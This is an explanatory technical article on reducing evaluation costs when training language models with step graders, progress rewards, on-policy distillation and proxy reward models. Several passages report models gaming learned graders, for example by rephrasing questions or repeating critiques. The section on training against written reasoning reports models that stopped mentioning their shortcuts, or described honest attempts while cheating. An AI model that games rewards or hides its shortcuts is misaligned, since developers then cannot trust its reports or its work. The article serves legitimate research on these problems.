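With eight continuations and a true chance of 50%, this is 0.18. A ten-step solution then takes 80 final-answer checks. (The last step could get by with one check, since the solution is already finished, which would bring the total down to 73.)

To find out how much a single step helped, the developer has to subtract one estimate from another, and their errors combine:

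| Continuations per step | Standard error of one label | Standard error of a difference | Checks for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 320 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2,000 |

If a step raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, eight continuations are too few to detect the difference. A grader trained on many thousands of solutions can average out some of the sampling noise if similar steps appear often enough.

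If each check only compares two numbers, 80 checks cost almost nothing, and the main expense is the computation for writing the continuations. But if each check takes an expert an hour, labeling one ten-step solution takes 80 hours, whereas an expert could find the first mistake in about an hour by reading the solution once. At eight checks per label, producing 800,000 labels would take 6.4 million checks, compared with 75,000 human readings. The method therefore suits evaluators that cost almost nothing per call, but developers have the least reason to limit calls to those evaluators.

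A developer who only wants to find where a failed solution went wrong can save some checks by testing the middle step first, then the middle of whichever half contains the mistake, and so on. Four tests are enough for a ten-step solution, which comes to 32 checks if each test uses eight continuations. But one misleading estimate can send the search into the wrong half.

These labels also measure how often the model succeeds from a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of finishing a hard problem from a correct partial solution, there is a 92% chance that all eight continuations fail and the last step gets a label of zero. A wrong step gets a high label if the model usually corrects it later.

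A strong language model can also label the steps in place of a person. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used one to label only the solutions, from a pool of more than a million, that its current grader was most uncertain about. The resulting grader scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions, and its annotation used 6% as many generated tokens as comparable work. This score measures the grader's accuracy, and a learner trained against the grader might still exploit its errors.

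### Picking an answer and training a model

A developer can use a finished grader to pick the best of many answers from a model that stays as it is, or to supply rewards that change the model. Much of the early enthusiasm for step graders came from picking. Uesato and colleagues measured both, on a 70-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Errors in the model's single answer | Errors after a grader helps pick from 96 answers |
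|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| The same, then final-answer rewards | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| The same, then rewards from an outcome grader | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| The same, then rewards from a step grader | 34.4% | 12.9% |

The outcome grader is a learned model that predicts whether the final answer will be right. Picking among several of the model's answers cut the error rate by almost two thirds without changing the model. Training with the step grader lowered the error rate for single answers to 34.4%, which was barely better than training on final answers alone and worse than training with the outcome grader.

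The training method was *expert iteration*, a simpler method related to policy gradients. At every step, the model generated 96 candidates for the next step, the grader picked one, and the model continued from that step. The model then learned to imitate the resulting solutions.

The step grader trained on only 1,560 human-labeled solutions, which could explain its weak results. But it started as a copy of the outcome grader, which had trained on about 680,000 automatically checked solutions, so the human labels added to that earlier training.

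Uesato and colleagues also looked at how often models reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. One model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. Human readers found a mistake in 19.8% of the correct-answer solutions from a model that had learned from a few examples and final-answer rewards, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated worked solutions. For the models in the last two rows of the table, again with a grader picking the answer, the rate was 3.4% with the outcome grader and 3.8% with the step grader. Raters disagreed so much that either figure could plausibly be anywhere from near 0% to 7%.

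An outcome grader judged steps surprisingly well, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer, which would mean that final-answer checks alone can produce a passable step grader. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to the right answer.

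Lightman and colleagues used their graders to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the step grader's top choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 answers to choose from for each question, the step grader got 72.9% right, an outcome grader 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%. The two graders had been trained on different sets of solutions, and the outcome grader's set was about ten times as large.

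In a smaller experiment that made the comparison fair, Lightman and colleagues replaced the human labelers with their large step grader. For the same solutions, it either located the first mistake or gave one verdict on the whole. Graders trained on the locations were better at every dataset size. This is direct evidence that a learner gains more from a fuller report of the same evaluation, at least when the learner is itself a grader. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so a verdict of "wrong" adds little information. Lightman and colleagues think this also explains the results of Uesato and colleagues, because in the Lightman data a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels gave similar performance.

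A grader that is good at picking answers won't necessarily work well as a reward in training. When the grader only picks, the answers come from a model that has never been trained on its scores. In training, thousands of updates push the model towards answers the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report that graders built from repeated continuations had so far improved on outcome graders by only 1–2%. They argued against scoring each step by its Q-value, as these graders did, because even a useless step gets a high score if it starts from a promising position. They reward the step's advantage instead, which has the form that the shaping theorem allows.

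The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If the learner does, the step rewards don't change the average direction of the update, because a policy gradient with a final score already credits each action with its advantage in expectation. Methods such as VinePPO, which sample continuations from the learner, can still make the update less noisy. Setlur and colleagues therefore have a different model, which they call the *prover*, finish the solutions.

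A prover that is too good is useless, because it succeeds from anywhere and no step makes a difference to it. One simple way to build a prover is to give the learner $K$ tries and count a success if any of them works. If the learner's own chance is $q$, the prover's is $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose a step raises $q$ from 0.10 to 0.20:

| Tries | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Reward for the step |
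|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In their tests on picking, four tries worked better than two or 32. The prover also has to agree roughly with the learner about which steps are good, since the learner shouldn't be taught steps that help only the prover. This may be why Prakash and Buvanesh could not rescue their learner with competent helper models.

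In their training experiments, Setlur and colleagues fitted a grader to predict a prover's progress and added its scores to the final-answer reward. Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters were more than 7 points more accurate after this training than with outcome rewards alone, and they reached the accuracy of outcome-only training five to six times sooner. The best prover for both models was a two-billion-parameter model that they soon overtook. Separately, using the grader to search among partial solutions was over 8 points more accurate than using an outcome grader to choose among complete answers, and it took 1.5 to 5 times less computation.

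They also tried rewarding learners with a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance. The learners ended up only rephrasing the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so each one earned a high score.

The five-to-sixfold gain is measured in training iterations and excludes the final-answer checks used to label the grader's data. Suppose a run would have needed 300,000 evaluations and the grader cuts this to 50,000. The 250,000 evaluations saved would be enough to label about 3,100 ten-step solutions, at 80 checks per solution. If training the grader takes more labeled solutions than that, it uses more evaluations than it saves.

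With two continuations per step, the same budget would cover 12,500 solutions. Setlur and colleagues found that, with a small budget, covering more solutions helped more than measuring each step precisely. Extra continuations per step were more useful with a larger budget. A developer can also spread this budget over several training runs by reusing one grader, although it may misjudge solutions from models that write differently from the ones it learned on.

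### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step graders early in the development of DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects reached their results, lists DeepSeek's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step grader also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the model finds ways to score well without doing the task better, so the grader needs repeated retraining.

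*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports this kind of hacking with another learned grader, which scored helpfulness. Models learned to write responses that the grader rated highly, but they got worse at complex reasoning.

DeepSeek's decision made sense in its own case because simple rules could check its mathematics answers with very little computation. A step grader would have saved little, and it would have added new ways to fail and a retraining pipeline to maintain. A developer whose evaluator is a human expert has much more to gain. But exploitation of the grader is also more dangerous there, because a developer who makes few true evaluations will take longer to notice it.

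Defining a step has proved manageable in some settings. Setlur and colleagues cut solutions at line breaks, which works because they ask only whether the chance of success changed. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching documents, where each step is naturally a search, a piece of reasoning or an answer. A language model labeled the steps, and its labels matched the researchers' own 84% of the time on 50 trajectories.

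Judging steps looks like a more persistent problem, because more labels won't help much if the judges don't share a standard. *PRO-Step* also compared its labels with those of a frontier model, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeler had to decide whether a passage contributed useful new information. Reasoning steps made up 10% of that sample, so the figure is rough. Still, it suggests that two competent judges can barely agree on the kind of step that a mathematician or a research planner mostly produces.

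Models have also continued to exploit learned graders. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques earned a process reward for making the same points as human critics. When the reward measured only how many of the human points it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalized superfluous points worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The fix was to have the model that compares the critiques check for repetition first. The falling outcome reward helped expose the problem, which is a good reason to keep running some true evaluations even after a step grader is in place.

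One response is to replace the learned grader with a program that checks each step against a declared specification of its expected inputs and outputs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that learned step graders bring back the gameability that automatic answer checks had removed. The program needs no step labels and involves no learned judgment to exploit. However, meeting a specification of form doesn't show whether a step was sensible, and a lot of expert work has no such specification.

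Training results since DeepSeek's decision are mixed. The learner in Gernitis's small experiment collapsed when trained with a step grader, and training with Singh and colleagues' success predictor worked about as well as plain GRPO. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* found that step rewards helped, but its rewards came from reference solutions. Setlur and colleagues trained against a fixed grader and kept their gains, so DeepSeek's "inevitably" is too strong. But their sixfold figure is probably not typical, because none of the later experiments came close to it.

 

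### When training acts on the written reasoning

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that final-answer rewards teach models to guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it, since guessing always beats giving up and a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. The paper suggests penalizing the process as well as the outcome, but nobody has yet run a controlled training experiment to test the conjecture.

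Grading a model's private reasoning can make it less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training a model on what it writes while thinking, using an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), vocabulary related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

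If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$). In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them as often.

Lightman and colleagues had expected judging the process to make models safer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written reasoning need not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Google's run supports that caution. The steps that people graded in 2022 and 2023 were the solution itself, so improving the steps improved the solution. A current model's private reasoning is also evidence about what the model is doing, and rewarding how that reasoning reads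 encourages changes to the evidence.

An admission in the model's reasoning is often the quickest way to catch a shortcut. Without one, a reviewer has to find the shortcut in the work itself, which makes evaluation slower. A developer who doesn't apply rewards to the private reasoning can still reward steps in the visible solution, or actions such as searches and test runs.

A model's written reasoning can stop being informative even when it isn't graded. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained a model with a common penalty that keeps its outputs close to those of its original version. The model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

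## Scoring every token with a teacher model

A step grader has to learn from labels, and its developer has to decide what counts as a step. On-policy distillation avoids both problems when a better language model already exists. That model, the *teacher*, scores every token that the learner, or *student*, writes. The score measures how likely the teacher would have been to write the same token in the same place, not whether the token is correct.

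### From probabilities to rewards

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes the procedure:

1. The student attempts a task, and the training program records the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the attempt once, which yields its own probability for each of those tokens.
3. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities becomes the token's reward.
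4. A policy-gradient update uses that reward as the token's credit.

In symbols, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $x$ is the task and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written so far.

Suppose the task is to work out 2 + 3 × 4, and the student begins "First add 2". With made-up probabilities, the rewards are:

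| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.18 |
| add | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.08 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The penalty falls on "add", where the solution goes wrong. The next token, "2", is part of the same mistake but gets no penalty, because the teacher would also write "2" after "First add". Under plain GRPO, all three tokens would get the same negative credit. Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example, in which the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began each misleading phrase, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

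If the only alternative to "add" is "multiply", the student gives it a probability of 0.2 and the teacher 0.9, so its reward is +1.50. The average reward at this position, weighted by the student's probabilities, is $0.8 \times (-2.08) + 0.2 \times 1.50 = -1.36$. This average equals minus the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, so it is never positive and is zero only when the two agree. The method therefore trains the student to imitate the teacher. The student learns what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes, unlike a student that copies the teacher's finished solutions.

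Scoring requires only one extra pass of the teacher model over each attempt, with no test suite or expert. The teacher can also score unfinished attempts.

### What the savings leave out

Thinking Machines Lab compared this signal directly with a final score. It first trained an eight-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's performance in fewer than ten steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The lab reports that distillation needed 7 to 10 times fewer gradient steps and estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less computation. The reduction in computation is larger because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches. In another run, the student roughly matched the teacher after training on 5,120 attempts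 at a single problem.

The copy learned quickly because the original run had already used the evaluator to find the better behaviour, so these figures do not show that a teacher's scores can replace the evaluator. Across both stages, the developer needed about 80 steps and all the original evaluations to produce a second model as good as the first. Thinking Machines Lab gives a similar interpretation, that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a strategy, while distillation only has to copy the one that worked.

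Distillation therefore saves compute when transferring an ability to another model, not when discovering it in the first place. This is still valuable if the developer wants several models, or a smaller one. The lab also quotes a comparison by the Qwen team, which also started with an existing teacher. Distillation raised a student to 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

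### Which model should get the problems

A developer who needs evaluations anyway can still choose which model to train with them. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who has a fixed pool of about 17,000 checkable mathematics problems and wants a good model with 1.7 billion parameters. The developer can train that model on the problems directly with GRPO, or first train an eight-billion-parameter teacher on them and then transfer what it has learned to the smaller model.

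The transfer has two stages. In a warm-up, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on solutions that the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation follows, on the student's own solutions. Sang and colleagues tested the full procedure and then removed one part at a time:

| Training of the 1.7B student | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student itself | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Trained 8B teacher, both transfer stages | 79.3% | 25.2% |
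| Same 8B teacher without GRPO training, both stages | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Trained 8B teacher, no warm-up | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Trained 8B teacher, imitation of its solutions only | 76.0% | 22.4% |

Their explanation depends on two conditions. The first is that the teacher must score well on the real reward, since the student can only be pulled towards what the teacher does. The third row tests this with a teacher that had no GRPO training. That teacher was nearly five times the student's size, but learning from it was worse than having no teacher. When the teacher had instead imitated solutions from a much larger model, the student's score fell in between, at 76.9%.

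The second condition is that the teacher and student must each give a reasonable probability to what the other would write. If the student writes a token with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the reward is −8.5, which outweighs the rewards for dozens of ordinary tokens. The student also almost never writes the tokens the teacher rates most likely, so it rarely gets a chance to learn them. The warm-up brings the two models closer before distillation starts, and leaving it out lowered the MATH score by 1.7 points.

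A further control separates the effect of dense rewards from that of a larger teacher. When the teacher was a GRPO-trained model of the same size as the student, the student reached 76.5%, which is 0.6 points above direct GRPO and within the margin of error. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the larger model learning more from the same problems, with on-policy distillation passing part of what it learned to the student.

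The order of the results was the same with Llama models on mathematics and with Qwen2.5 models on programming. In the Llama test, an eight-billion-parameter student scored 55.4% on MATH with an untrained 70-billion-parameter teacher, 59.8% with direct GRPO and 62.1% with the teacher trained first. The margins of error in all these tests account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, so the smaller gaps are less certain than they look.

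The teacher-first route used about four times as much computation as direct training. Giving the student roughly four times the computation without a teacher raised its score only to 76.1%, so computation alone does not explain the difference. Sang and colleagues gave both routes the same number of problems but did not fix the number of judged attempts. Their comparison suits a developer whose main expense is writing problems with reliable graders. A developer who pays an expert to judge each attempt would need a comparison at equal numbers of judged attempts, which the study does not include.

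Training the student on real rewards became worthwhile again after the transfer. When Sang and colleagues used half the problems for the teacher and the transfer, the student reached 75.4%. GRPO on the other half then raised its score to 78.5%, while the same amount of GRPO on problems already used raised it to 75.7%. Using all the problems for the teacher still gave a slightly better result, 79.3%.

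### Why a better teacher can fail

A teacher's test score is a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. The clearest evidence in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) comes from running distillation backwards. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the same model before that training. The student lost all its gains from reinforcement learning. A seven-billion-parameter teacher from the same family scored slightly higher than the student on benchmarks, yet distilling from it lowered the student's performance to almost the same level.

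Li and colleagues conclude that the larger teacher had learned from the same data in the same way, so it had little new to pass on. The experiment also warns developers with expensive evaluators that a few hundred steps with the wrong teacher can erase improvements that took many evaluations to achieve.

Even a suitable teacher can give a high probability to a plausible wrong answer, or a low probability to a correct solution that takes an unfamiliar route. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by producing text the teacher rates as probable. That rules out one kind of reward hacking, but the student can still be rewarded for reproducing the teacher's errors.

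The teacher's scores are also much less informative than their number suggests. Ko, Abdali and colleagues report in *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* that most tokens receive almost no credit, while a few large penalties can dominate the update and suppress reasonable lines of thought too early. Their method controls which tokens receive the teacher's feedback and how strongly, and they report up to 12 times better sample efficiency than recent alternatives. Li and colleagues made the signal denser still by comparing the two models on the 16 or 64 most likely tokens at each position, but this worked only about as well as using just the token the student wrote.

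The scores also don't reliably point to mistakes. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) measured the average disagreement between a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an eight-billion-parameter teacher. On mathematics, this average separated right from wrong attempts no better than chance, and the largest disagreements within a wrong attempt could fall on ordinary words.

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result with other models and a different measure, the average log ratio. A correct attempt scored higher than a wrong one about 73% of the time with one teacher and 75% with another. But the student learned well from the first teacher and not at all from the second, so being able to rank finished attempts is evidently not enough to make a teacher useful. Li and colleagues suspect that the second teacher's signals at different tokens largely cancelled out in the update, but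 have not tested this.

Long outputs worsen the problem because the teacher has to continue from text that looks less and less like its own. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over the student's long attempts at various points. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Output limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best in training, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable in their later stages. At 15,000, the student's choices became erratic first near the end of its answers and then progressively earlier.

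This is awkward for the tasks where evaluations cost most, since those often involve long attempts.

### Letting the evaluator decide when to trust the teacher

Several methods from 2026 use the result of each attempt to filter the teacher's signal. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) trains the student on a successful attempt only if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and on a failed attempt only if the teacher gives it a lower one. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same rule. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to single tokens, keeping only the teacher's positive rewards in a correct attempt and only its penalties in a wrong one.

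Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, adjust how far the student should follow the teacher. For each group of attempts at one problem, they calculate the correlation $c$ between the pass/fail results and the teacher's preferences. The student then aims for a distribution proportional to

$$\pi_T^{\,1+\lambda c}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,-\lambda c}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the student's starting model and $\lambda$ is 0.25. If the teacher prefers the attempts that passed, $c$ is positive and the student aims slightly past the teacher, exaggerating the ways it differs from the starting model. If the teacher prefers the failures, the student stops short of it.

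All four methods beat plain distillation on average. The benchmarks differ from row to row, so only the two scores within a row are comparable:

| Method | Student's size | Plain distillation | With the evaluator's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 1.5B | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| Gan and colleagues | 8B | 44.3 | 49.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | 4B | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | 4B | 64.7 | 66.4 |
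| Shi and colleagues | 1.7B | 50.9 | 53.3 |

Lin and colleagues also reversed their filter, keeping only the tokens it would normally remove. The score fell to 44.6, so the benefit depends on which tokens the filter keeps.

It is less clear that the filters work by removing wrong answers that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does. Gan and colleagues' filter removed 49% of attempts in one setting and 68% in another, but the teacher gave a higher probability than the student to fewer than 8% of all attempts, right or wrong. At least 88% of the removed attempts must therefore have been correct ones to which the teacher gave a lower probability. This would be expected even from a good teacher, because the average log ratio is negative whenever the two models differ. The removed attempts were also useful for training, since a student trained only on them rose from 26.3 to 43.4,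 almost as high as with plain distillation.

These filters also require evaluations, and distillation appeals to a developer with an expensive evaluator mainly because it needs none. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, distillation raised a model from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 using about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each. Filtering those attempts would have taken roughly 300,000 evaluations.

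Many of the evaluations would also have given the learner no information. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with the smaller student, about 65% of groups of four had identical results, which leaves the correlation undefined. The method then falls back on aiming past the teacher by a fixed amount. When it did that for every group, with no evaluator, the two students scored 65.3 and 52.3. Using the evaluator's results raised each score by only about one point.

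The teacher's scores can be more useful when every attempt fails and GRPO provides no learning signal. Tiwari and colleagues add them to GRPO only for failed attempts and give them the most weight when the whole group fails. The scores don't depend on comparing attempts within the group, so they can differ from token to token even if no attempt succeeds. With two small student models, the method raised average accuracy on programming problems by 1.7 and 1.8 points over GRPO. On mathematics, average accuracy stayed within half a point of GRPO's, although the students more often got at least one of eight attempts right.

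### When no better teacher exists

A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, but a model that is better at one thing can still be useful. Sang and colleagues describe how Xiaomi built MiMo-V2-Flash by training specialists in different domains and then distilling them into one student, with a suitable specialist scoring each task. Training each specialist still requires evaluations, but the student can learn from the specialists without a second round of them.

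An older version of a model can also serve as the teacher for skills that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained an assistant on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original assistant brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose to 41%.

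A model can act as its own teacher for new skills. In *self-distillation*, the student attempts a task as usual. The teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a demonstration or the result of the attempt, and it scores the student's tokens in the ordinary way. If the teacher's prompt in the arithmetic example includes the answer, 14, its probability for "add" might fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The token's reward is then $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, due entirely to the extra information.

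Sang and colleagues point out that this kind of teacher meets the overlap condition almost automatically, because the two copies differ only in what they have read. The other condition is harder to meet, because the teacher copy is better only to the extent that the extra information helps it. If that information is a pass/fail result, each attempt still needs an evaluation, and the model has to infer which tokens caused a failure. A note that the answer was wrong may hardly change the teacher copy's probabilities on a problem it can't solve. A worked solution or an expert's comments should change them more, but they take more effort to produce. A copy that has seen the answer may also give higher probability to stating it than to deriving it, which would teach the student to guess.

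## Written feedback and learned stand-ins for the evaluator

A developer can also collect an expert's judgements on a small share of whole attempts and have a cheaper model imitate them. This model, the *stand-in reward* (in the literature, a proxy reward model), then scores all the other attempts. Learners can exploit its mistakes, as they do with step graders, so developers use it in a loop:

1. Train the learner against the stand-in's scores.
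2. At intervals, send a sample of the learner's latest attempts to the real evaluator.
3. Stop when the real evaluator's scores no longer rise.
4. Collect fresh judgements on the current learner's attempts and use them to update the stand-in.
5. Return to the first step.

The checks are necessary because of *over-optimization*, in which the stand-in's score keeps rising while the real evaluator's score falls.

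### How long a stand-in stays useful

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by letting a six-billion-parameter model play the human judge. They trained smaller stand-ins on its preferences, trained learners against the stand-ins, and tracked both scores. Except very near the start of training, the real score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

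where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the current learner and its starting model. $\alpha$ sets how much the learner gains from drifting at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the stand-in's errors cancel the gain. The real score peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. More labels generally raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, stand-ins of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing the learner for drifting worked like stopping early and did not improve the real score at a given amount of drift.

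*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the stand-in is a language model applying a list of written criteria. In one run, the real score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the stand-in's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the learner was worse than at step 240.

Buying more labels at the outset delays the peak, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the real gain is at most

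$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$ and no limit on drift, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 $\sigma$ and a million allow 5.4 $\sigma$. A thousand times as many labels thus raise the ceiling by only 38%. The same square-root-of-a-logarithm shape fitted their experiments with real language models closely.

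All of those comparisons came from a fixed starting model. The formula doesn't cover the loop's later judgements, which are of work by a learner that has already improved. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the loop with small models, again using a larger model as the judge. Each round made the stand-in more reliable, though the gains shrank after the third.

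Two of their choices mattered a lot. Training each new stand-in on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest, and it needs no extra evaluations. Restarting the learner from its original state in each round was the most robust option, because a learner that had been badly over-optimized rarely recovered. Restarting means generating more attempts, but this is acceptable when the main expense is judging them.

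### What a critique adds to a score

Suppose two stories on the same topic get 55 and 75 points. The better one is longer, contains more dialogue and has an ending that follows from its opening. A stand-in trained only on the scores could attribute the difference to any of these features. If it rewards length, the learner will write longer and longer stories. A critique that praises the ending and ignores the length rules out length as the explanation, and the evaluator can write it from the same reading that produced the score.

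Ye and Benton tested this idea on two tasks that have no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and then scored the output from 0 to 100. The stand-in was a copy of the model in training, so it was much weaker than the expert.

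They first trained each learner directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured every cheaper method by the share of that improvement it achieved, the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{start}}}$$

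For stories, recovering 35% of the gap means a gain of about 14 points. The table gives the share recovered and the reduction in expert samples compared with direct training:

| Stand-in | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Given an improved prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
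| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The improved prompts contained either example gradings or a rubric that a strong model wrote after comparing the expert's judgements with the stand-in's. For stories, nearly all the benefit of the rubrics came in the first round. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions.

Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needs a large first batch of critiques. Training on a small number made the story stand-in agree less with the expert than it had before training, so Ye and Benton started with at least 3,000. Fresh critiques also mattered. When they retrained the story learner from its original state, the stand-ins from the second and third rounds closed the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which was trained only on the untrained learner's stories, did not.

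To isolate the value of the critiques, they trained another stand-in on the same number of stories but gave it only the expert's scores. The learner over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update. The stand-in trained on full critiques was much more resistant to over-optimization, with updates 800 steps apart. Part of the difference may come from how the stand-ins produce scores, since the one trained on critiques writes out its reasoning first and the other predicts a number directly.

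Ye and Benton avoided that problem in a further test. They showed the stand-in the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own grading, and discarded any grading that mentioned the critique. They then trained it to produce the remaining gradings from the story alone. This closed about 80% of the gap, the same as when the stand-in also saw the scores. Experts who find it hard to score a piece of work could therefore provide only a critique.

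### What the savings cost

The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than direct training, so direct training must have used about 150,000. Recovering 80% of the gap by fine-tuning must have taken about 7,500. At one hour per judgement and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 75 years to provide the judgements for direct training and almost four years for fine-tuning, so a developer would still need a team even for fine-tuning.

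The rubric run used most of its 3,000 samples to select and check rubrics. Writing a rubric took only ten graded stories, while choosing the best three of 20 candidates took 800 validation samples, some of which later rounds could reuse. Each check for over-optimization took another 100.

Even 100 samples give only a rough check. If the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 11 points across stories (an assumed figure), the average of 100 scores has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.6, so a two-point fall could easily be chance. Measuring how well a stand-in agrees with the expert takes more samples. Ye and Benton found that a clean estimate needed about 1,000.

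Smaller samples can be badly misleading, especially if the developer also uses them to tune the stand-in. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a language-model judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to adjust its prompt. With the same prompt, the judge matched human labels 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

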